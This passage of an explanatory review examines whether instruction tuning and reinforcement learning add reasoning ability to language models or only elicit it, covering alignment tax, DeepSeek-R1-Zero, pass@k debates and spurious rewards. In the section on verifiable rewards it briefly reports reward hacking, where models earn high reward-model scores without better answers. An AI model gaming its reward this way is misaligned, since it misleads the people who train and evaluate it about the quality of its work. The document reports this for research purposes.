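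Schaeffer and colleagues then ran Codex with worked examples that had correct final answers but deliberately invalid reasoning. In one example, the reasoning was that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today is 11/12/2018. Average accuracy was almost as high as with valid reasoning and better than with direct prompting. A model can't learn a sound method from invalid steps, so the examples probably worked by prompting Codex to use methods it already had. But the invalid examples did contain some useful information. The one for Boolean expressions, for instance, correctly gives the order in which to apply "not", "and" and "or".

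### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is a common name for ability that a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. One example is the drop in public test scores that Ouyang and colleagues saw after PPO. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply the term to text-davinci-002. They found that it did better than code-davinci-002 on two of nine kinds of language task and similarly or worse on the rest, especially when the prompt contained solved examples.

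In one test, ACE 2005, models have to find the names of people, places and other things in a text. Without examples, the tuned model scored 35.5 out of 100 and the base model scored 25.1. With three examples, the tuned model stayed at 35.7 while the base model rose to 67.5. Tuning seems to have made the model better at following requests that come without examples, but worse at learning from examples.

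But the pattern reverses on CoNLL 2003, another test of finding names. Without examples, the base model, code-davinci-002, scored 69.0 and text-davinci-002 scored 54.7. With three examples, the base model scored 54.5 and text-davinci-002 scored 61.6. The base model's scores are much less certain because Ye, Chen and colleagues tested it on only 100 samples per dataset, compared with up to 1,000 for text-davinci-002.

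Zhang, Dugan and colleagues tested both models on the same questions, 1,000 for most tests, and filled the prompts with examples. With ordinary-language prompts, text-davinci-002 scored higher than its base model on six of twelve tests and lower on the other six. The two studies disagree about SQuAD, a reading test. Ye, Chen and colleagues found the base model ahead by 8.5 points with three examples, while Zhang, Dugan and colleagues found the tuned model ahead by 6.6. These results show little sign of a general loss in direct answering.

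Changing the base model had a far larger effect than tuning. On one of the twelve tests, the model has to match a step, such as erasing unnecessary lines, to its goal. On this test, davinci scored 34.7%, code-davinci-002 scored 92.4%, and its tuned version, text-davinci-002, scored 91.9%.

The evidence for an alignment tax is therefore stronger for few-shot CoT than for direct answers. But even for few-shot CoT, calling the loss an alignment tax doesn't explain it. Ouyang and colleagues observed an alignment tax after reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning alone. text-davinci-003, which did go through reinforcement learning, lost less than text-davinci-002.

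Tuning may have damaged the model's ability to reason. Or the model may have kept that ability but made less use of worked examples, because its tuning data consisted mostly of requests without them. Fu, Peng and colleagues saw small models lose the ability to use few-shot prompts after this kind of tuning.

On GSM8K, the tuned model scored 16.2 points below the base model with Wei and colleagues' examples and 11.2 points below it in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*. The second set of scores probably comes from prompts with longer, more complex examples. If so, those examples raised the tuned model's score by 8.5 points and the base model's by 3.5, and at least part of the apparent loss from tuning depended on the prompt.

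### Different tuning on the same open base model

FeedME is only one kind of tuning, and its data probably contained little written reasoning. Other kinds can have a much larger effect on the same base. Alibaba and DeepSeek both tuned Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba made a general assistant, and DeepSeek trained its version on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, ran the two models through the same tests:

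| Test | Alibaba's version | DeepSeek's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80.2 | 92.6 | +12.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 70.3 | +54.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 80.9 | 89.7 | +8.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 24.1 | 69.4 | +45.3 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.9 | 78.7 | −3.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat answers) | 81.9 | 26.2 | −55.7 |

The base model evidently does not determine how well its tuned versions reason. The choice of tuning changed AIME scores by almost 55 points, about as much as the change of base model changed MultiArith scores in 2022. However, the model tuned for reasoning was far worse at chat.

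These figures rule out a strong version of the base-model view, that tuning hardly matters once the base is fixed. Because they are accuracies, they don't show how much either model gains from writing out its steps. They also don't show whether training on the traces added new skills or brought out existing ones.

### Open models with a checkpoint for every stage

To tell which part of the tuning made the difference, researchers need a copy of the model from each stage, not just two finished models to compare. The Allen Institute for AI has published these copies, along with the training data. *Tülu 3* (2024) described three tuning stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one, without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),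 a name that *Tülu 3* introduced. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this last stage brought notable improvements at more than one model size.

The institute's Olmo 3 models have the most complete public record. The reasoning version with 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3 Think, went through six stages:

| Stage | Amount | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 5.5 trillion tokens | Web pages, scientific PDFs and other ordinary text |
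| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs | Mathematics, code and questions, with some instruction data and thinking traces |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | Long documents, many of them scientific PDFs |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Post-training took about 9 days in all | Example answers with long thinking traces |
| DPO | | Pairs of better and worse answers |
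| RLVR | | Difficult problems, many with answers that a program can check |

Ettinger and colleagues report gains from each of the three tuning stages. They found that running the last stage longer improved the model further, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. It scores 96.2% on MATH, 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 88.6% on BIG-Bench Hard.

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct scores 49.2%, 4.6% and 65.6% on the same tests. The newer model has a different base as well as different tuning, so the whole difference can't be attributed to tuning alone. Comparing text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 has the same problem. The useful comparisons are between successive checkpoints of one model.

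Comparisons that hold the base model fixed still need care if the aim is to measure the CoT gain. Olmo 3 Think writes a thinking trace before every answer, so it has no natural direct-answer score to subtract from its CoT score. Many ordinary tuned models cause a milder version of this problem. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 tuned models for only a final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens, and most of those contained reasoning.

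They compared this with a "forced" answer. The researchers write the opening of the answer for the model and stop it after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason. If C is accuracy with a chain of thought, F is forced accuracy and w is the share of long replies, then the gain measured against requested answers should be roughly

(1 − w)(C − F)

Suppose a base model scores 20% when forced to answer directly and 60% when prompted to reason first, and never reasons unless asked. Chain-of-thought prompting then raises its score by 40 points. Now suppose tuning only makes the model reason in half of the answers that are meant to be direct. If these longer answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and the short ones as accurate as forced answers, the direct score rises to 40%. The measured gain falls to 20 points, although the model's ability is the same.

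The effect can be large. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, gained 2.7 points on MATH-500 compared with its requested answers and 16.0 compared with its forced ones. It gave long replies to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over the requested answers, close to the measured 2.7.

Ariel and colleagues tested no base models, so the size of this effect between a base model and its tuned version is unknown. It probably did little to distort the few-shot comparison of code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002, because Wei and colleagues' direct prompts included example questions with answers but no working. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before each GSM8K problem, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

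### Mid-training and the meaning of "base model"

Any test that holds the base model fixed needs a clear line between pretraining and tuning, and mid-training has blurred that line. Mid-training comes after the main pretraining run and uses a much smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but some of the texts are the kind that developers would otherwise save for tuning.

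Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces in Olmo 3's mid-training "to lay groundwork for post-training". They also chose among data mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to later tuning. The model produced by these early stages, Olmo 3 Base, has had no separate instruction-tuning stage, but its training data already included examples of people making requests and models reasoning through them.

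Instructions and reasoning traces can be a small share of mid-training data and still amount to a lot of text. If they made up 1% of 100 billion tokens, that would be a billion tokens, more than 75 times a generous estimate for the human demonstrations behind InstructGPT. If a base model trained on this mix reasons well when prompted, the ability was present before tuning, but it may have come from either the ordinary text or the traces.

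Olmo 3's checkpoint from before mid-training is public, so researchers can study mid-training as a separate stage. A large CoT gain in that checkpoint would show that ordinary pretraining was enough. If the gain appeared only after mid-training, that would suggest the reasoning data was responsible, even though the model was still called a base model. Outside researchers can't run this test on many other models. Alibaba has not released the base model of Qwen3-32B, and other developers release a base model without its mid-training data.

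The same uncertainty applies to code-davinci-002. OpenAI could have mixed instructions and worked solutions into its training text without a separate tuning stage. In that case, OpenAI's description of it as a base model and Fu, Peng and Khot's description of it as partly tuned would both be reasonable. Part of its lead over davinci would then come from the kind of data people usually associate with instruction tuning.

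## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning ability or only makes it use its existing ability more often. Reinforcement learning on a base model is a good way to test this, because the model learns only from its own answers and their scores, never from worked solutions.

### Rewards for preferred answers and for correct answers

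Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, which may include a clear, confident solution that is wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only answers that pass a program's check, so a persuasive style doesn't increase the reward.

Models can also learn to get high scores from a reward model without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek gives this as a reason for using only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks. It used preference-based rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because reward hacking appeared when it used them for longer.

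Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 can't show whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability, because OpenAI trained both models with FeedME, a supervised fine-tuning method. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003, but the rewards came from a reward model. The evidence on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from later models.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

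DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. It prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own tags. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same question. The model writes G answers, 16 in this case, with rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

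Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward without the format score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Much of the dispute is about the case where all 16 answers are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

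Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The answers grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. During training, the model also began to check its work and try other approaches. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning when it made the finished DeepSeek-R1.

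DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a base model can learn to reason at length without demonstrations to imitate. The ability may not have been new, though, because a large rise in single-attempt accuracy could come from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve sometimes.

### What base models did before the training

DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model interrupts a solution with "Wait, wait" to re-evaluate it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models for this kind of self-checking on 500 questions from MATH. Nearly all the models already did it, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote in one answer, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero did it more often, but self-checking did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

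The starting score also depends heavily on the template, the fixed text around each question. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

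Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why the models do best with no template. With a suitable set of training questions, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40% whichever template it used. The apparent gain is therefore about 32 points with DeepSeek's template and 7 points with the question alone, but most of the 32 points are accuracy that the model had lost by using the template.

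This objection applies less to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base seldom answered questions without a template, and DeepSeek's template made it answer more often. For other models, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose in an online review of claims about reinforcement learning that the trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given few-shot or chain-of-thought prompts, which require no extra training.

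Liu and colleagues also question whether longer answers indicate better reasoning. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000. This encourages long wrong answers. When they removed the division, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall.

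The gains from reinforcement learning depended heavily on pretraining. Llama-3.2-3B gained very little from reinforcement learning, but much more when it was first given further pretraining on mathematical text.

### How pass@k can separate the two explanations

If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, the base model should catch up in pass@k as the number of attempts, k, grows. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually generate n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The standard unbiased estimate is

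pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one.

Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 sets of five answers, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 77.8%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with the observed success rate of 20% as p, gives 67.2%. On average, this formula underestimates pass@k.

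The curves for a base model and its trained version can cross if training improves some problems at the expense of others. Imagine a test with two problems:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Solves 30% of the time | Solves 1% of the time | 15.5% | 96.2% |
| Trained model | Solves 90% of the time | Never solves | 45.0% | 50.0% |

The trained model is much better on one attempt but can now solve only one of the problems.

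### The case that the base model sets the limit

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. They gave each pair the same zero-shot prompts and used values of k up to 128 on most tests and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and another competition set.

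The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The starting models similarly overtook the trained ones on tests of programming and visual reasoning, although most of those starting models already had some tuning.

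Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it as training progressed. The table gives its percent accuracy on held-out competition problems from Omni-MATH and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
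| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Further training added little to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 on Omni-MATH by several points.

The paper's summary, that base models consistently overtake trained ones, is a little too strong for its runs with six reinforcement learning algorithms. All six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three were also slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. These differences are too small to show that training helped, but they don't show that the base model was better either.

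Comparing which problems each model solved gives more direct evidence. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not, and failed to solve four that its starting model had solved.

A base model might get some of these answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, which were solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, after they set aside an ambiguous case. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model find good solutions more efficiently but does not give it reasoning ability beyond the base model's. They left open whether longer training or better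 exploration could.

### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that ordinary pass@k overstates base models' ability because it counts lucky answers. This is a problem on AIME, where random guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would have about a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts.

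CoT-Pass@K counts an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. If one of the two correct answers in the earlier example came from faulty reasoning, only one of the ten answers counts, and the estimate at k = 5 falls from 77.8% to 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 50%.

The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, when both were measured by ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. The trained model stayed clearly ahead by CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to k = 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more important because the questions are newer than the base model. The gap was small on MATH-500 and AMC23 because the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva.

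Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning, because there were far too many solutions for people to read. They ran it several times on each solution and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. The model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, however, so it might have graded solutions in a similar style more leniently. The human checks by Yue and colleagues were more favorable to base models, but they covered only a handful of AIME problems and a smaller model.

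Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers favors correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of solutions that are sound. With large groups of answers, the average advantages are

- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning
- −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common even though the program never checks it.

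The proof fits the elicitation view just as well. It explains how sound reasoning becomes more frequent once the model produces some, but if it never produces any, there is nothing to reinforce. The gains in CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 also appeared within the first 20 training steps, which seems very early for a model to have learned new methods.

### Prolonged training

Another reply is that most experiments stop too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and others suggested that earlier work had trained models in a single domain, such as mathematics, and with too few steps for real exploration to begin. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after longer training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *AuXSpec* (2026) adds that the gains reported in *ProRL* were largest where the starting model was weak.

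Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models. Yang asked how much of each model's gain in pass@1 came from three sources:

- Finishing: the model answers before it runs out of tokens.
- Reliability: the model is right more often when it does finish.
- Reach: the model solves problems that its starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same count in the other direction.

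Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Leaving reach aside, finishing more answers accounts for (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.55 = 16.5 points of the 19.5-point gain, and greater reliability accounts for the other 0.60 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 3 points.

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing their answers accounted for 82% of the change across the models. It accounted for all of ProRL v2's gain on physics at the 8,000-token limit used in its training. Where the starting models already finished, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. About five of these successes (3.5%) held up under more sampling or a close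 reading.

These results are strong evidence against large gains in reach, but all 20 models started from "thinking models" that had already learned to reason at length, mostly from a stronger model's solutions. A raw base model might gain more from reinforcement learning.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, did start from a raw base model, with about a trillion parameters. They describe an early "discovery" phase that expands the limits of what the model can solve, then a much longer "sharpening" phase in which it improves within the new limits. They therefore think both sides of the debate are partly right. They say discovery "unlocks dormant pathways", which sounds much like elicitation. But if the limits do expand during training, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the base model fixes them.

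### Problems the base model never solves

RLVR should have the most trouble with problems on which a model's success rate is near zero, since a group of answers that are all wrong gives it nothing to learn from. *POPE* (2026) describes how this can create a loop in which a model keeps improving on easy problems and makes no progress on hard ones. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that learning a solution can take exponentially many steps when the base model is hardly more likely to produce it than random text generation would be.

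Several 2026 experiments had similar results. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops being valid. For seven of eight kinds of problem, none of roughly 8,500 attempts outside the formula's valid range earned a reward, and the model did not learn to solve them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one within 64 attempts. But its average success rate on them was already 23.5%, so these problems were a poor test of whether training adds a new ability.

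Training is also most likely to remove a model's ability to solve problems that it rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one 85% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can converge on a wrong approach before the model produces a rare correct answer, and that this explains why pass@k falls at large k.

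Losses of this kind can hide gains in total pass@256. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including some from a test the model had not trained on, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Some of the "unsolvable" problems may have had success rates too low to show up in 256 attempts, but sampling luck would less easily explain that rise.

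The largest recent gain comes from *AuXSpec*, where a 27-billion-parameter model writes formal specifications of what programs should do. Of 300 problems, the model could solve 33 within 256 attempts only after reinforcement learning, and one only before it. The trained model solved more problems with 8 attempts (88.2%) than the starting model did with 256 (85.7%). Its lead shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because it had few problems left to solve. The starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so these results show what reinforcement learning added to a tuned model.

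*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable association with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. This suggests that RLVR does more than strengthen features already in use. But a new feature could reflect a new writing habit, and its appearance doesn't show that the model can solve new problems.

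### Gains from random rewards

The most surprising evidence for elicitation is that some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
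| Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come largely from the model itself. The resulting score of about 71% is close to the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got from the model before reinforcement learning, just by removing its template.

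The effect of random or incorrect rewards depends on the model family. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from them, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the fact that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. It wrote code in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

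However, more code alone can't explain the whole gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have brought the score to 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6%, a gain of only about 8 points. The model must also have become more accurate on at least one kind of answer.

Researchers still dispute how random rewards could strengthen any of a model's habits. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to "clipping", a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08. In their account, random upward and downward updates then no longer cancel out, and the model becomes more likely to write what it already tends to write.

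*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists two rival explanations. One is contamination, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised many MATH-500 questions, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on Wu and colleagues' clean test. The other is that strong models can improve under random rewards regardless of model family, and that the clipping bias is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though the model almost never reasoned in code.

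The results with random rewards show that a large gain on a familiar test may involve no learning from feedback, but they don't show that correct rewards work the same way. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Experiments with known pretraining data

Nobody outside the companies knows what the base models in all these studies learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems that each needed between 2 and 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning and tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations. They counted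 an answer only if every step was correct, which also deals with the objection from Wen and colleagues.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, regardless of the training problems. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The base model could already solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but with difficulty. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's pass@128 had been close to zero. When the training problems were too easy or too hard, the model mostly just became more reliable.

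More reliable steps could explain how a model comes to solve problems it almost never solved before. If it gets each step of a 30-step problem right 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts, and pass@128 is about 15%. If practice on shorter problems raises this to 95% per step, without teaching the model any new kind of step, it succeeds in 21% of attempts and pass@128 is nearly 100%.

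A second experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from a zoo to a school. When none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data used the new setting, reinforcement learning could not make the models reason in it. When 1% of the data used it, even in simple two-operation problems, reinforcement learning taught the models to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

This is the clearest evidence that both sides can be right about different problems. Yue and colleagues used mathematics and programming tests that pretraining probably covered well, so little gain in pass@k would be expected. But the 1% threshold comes from tiny models and arithmetic problems of a single kind, so it may not apply to large models or ordinary text.

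### What each side would accept as proof

The decisive evidence against the view that the base model sets the limit would be a model trained with reinforcement learning that solves problems its base model never solves in any realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts. The solutions would have to be sound, and the problems could not appear in the training data. The base model would also need a suitable prompt and enough room to write out its answer. *AuXSpec* comes close to this result with a starting model that had already been tuned, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue come close with a tiny starting model.

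To change their minds, those who think RLVR adds ability would need to see the base model match the RLVR-trained model when only sound reasoning counts. The test would have to use new, difficult problems, and the training would have to be long and include problems at the edge of what the model can do. Yang's results meet some of these conditions, but not for raw base models.

These results would not settle the whole disagreement, because part of it is about what "new" means. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create an ability, but only when search, interaction or new information lets the model reach answers it could not otherwise reach. On that view, the ability should be credited to the whole process, not to the reward. Someone who considers search part of reinforcement learning could cite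 the same result as proof that reinforcement learning creates abilities.

Pass@k can also miss very rare abilities. Suppose a base model uses a method successfully once in 10,000 attempts. It would probably fail all 1,024 attempts at any one problem, but a training run with millions of answers could sample the method hundreds of times and reinforce it. The base model could already produce the method, but it couldn't have solved such problems reliably without the training.
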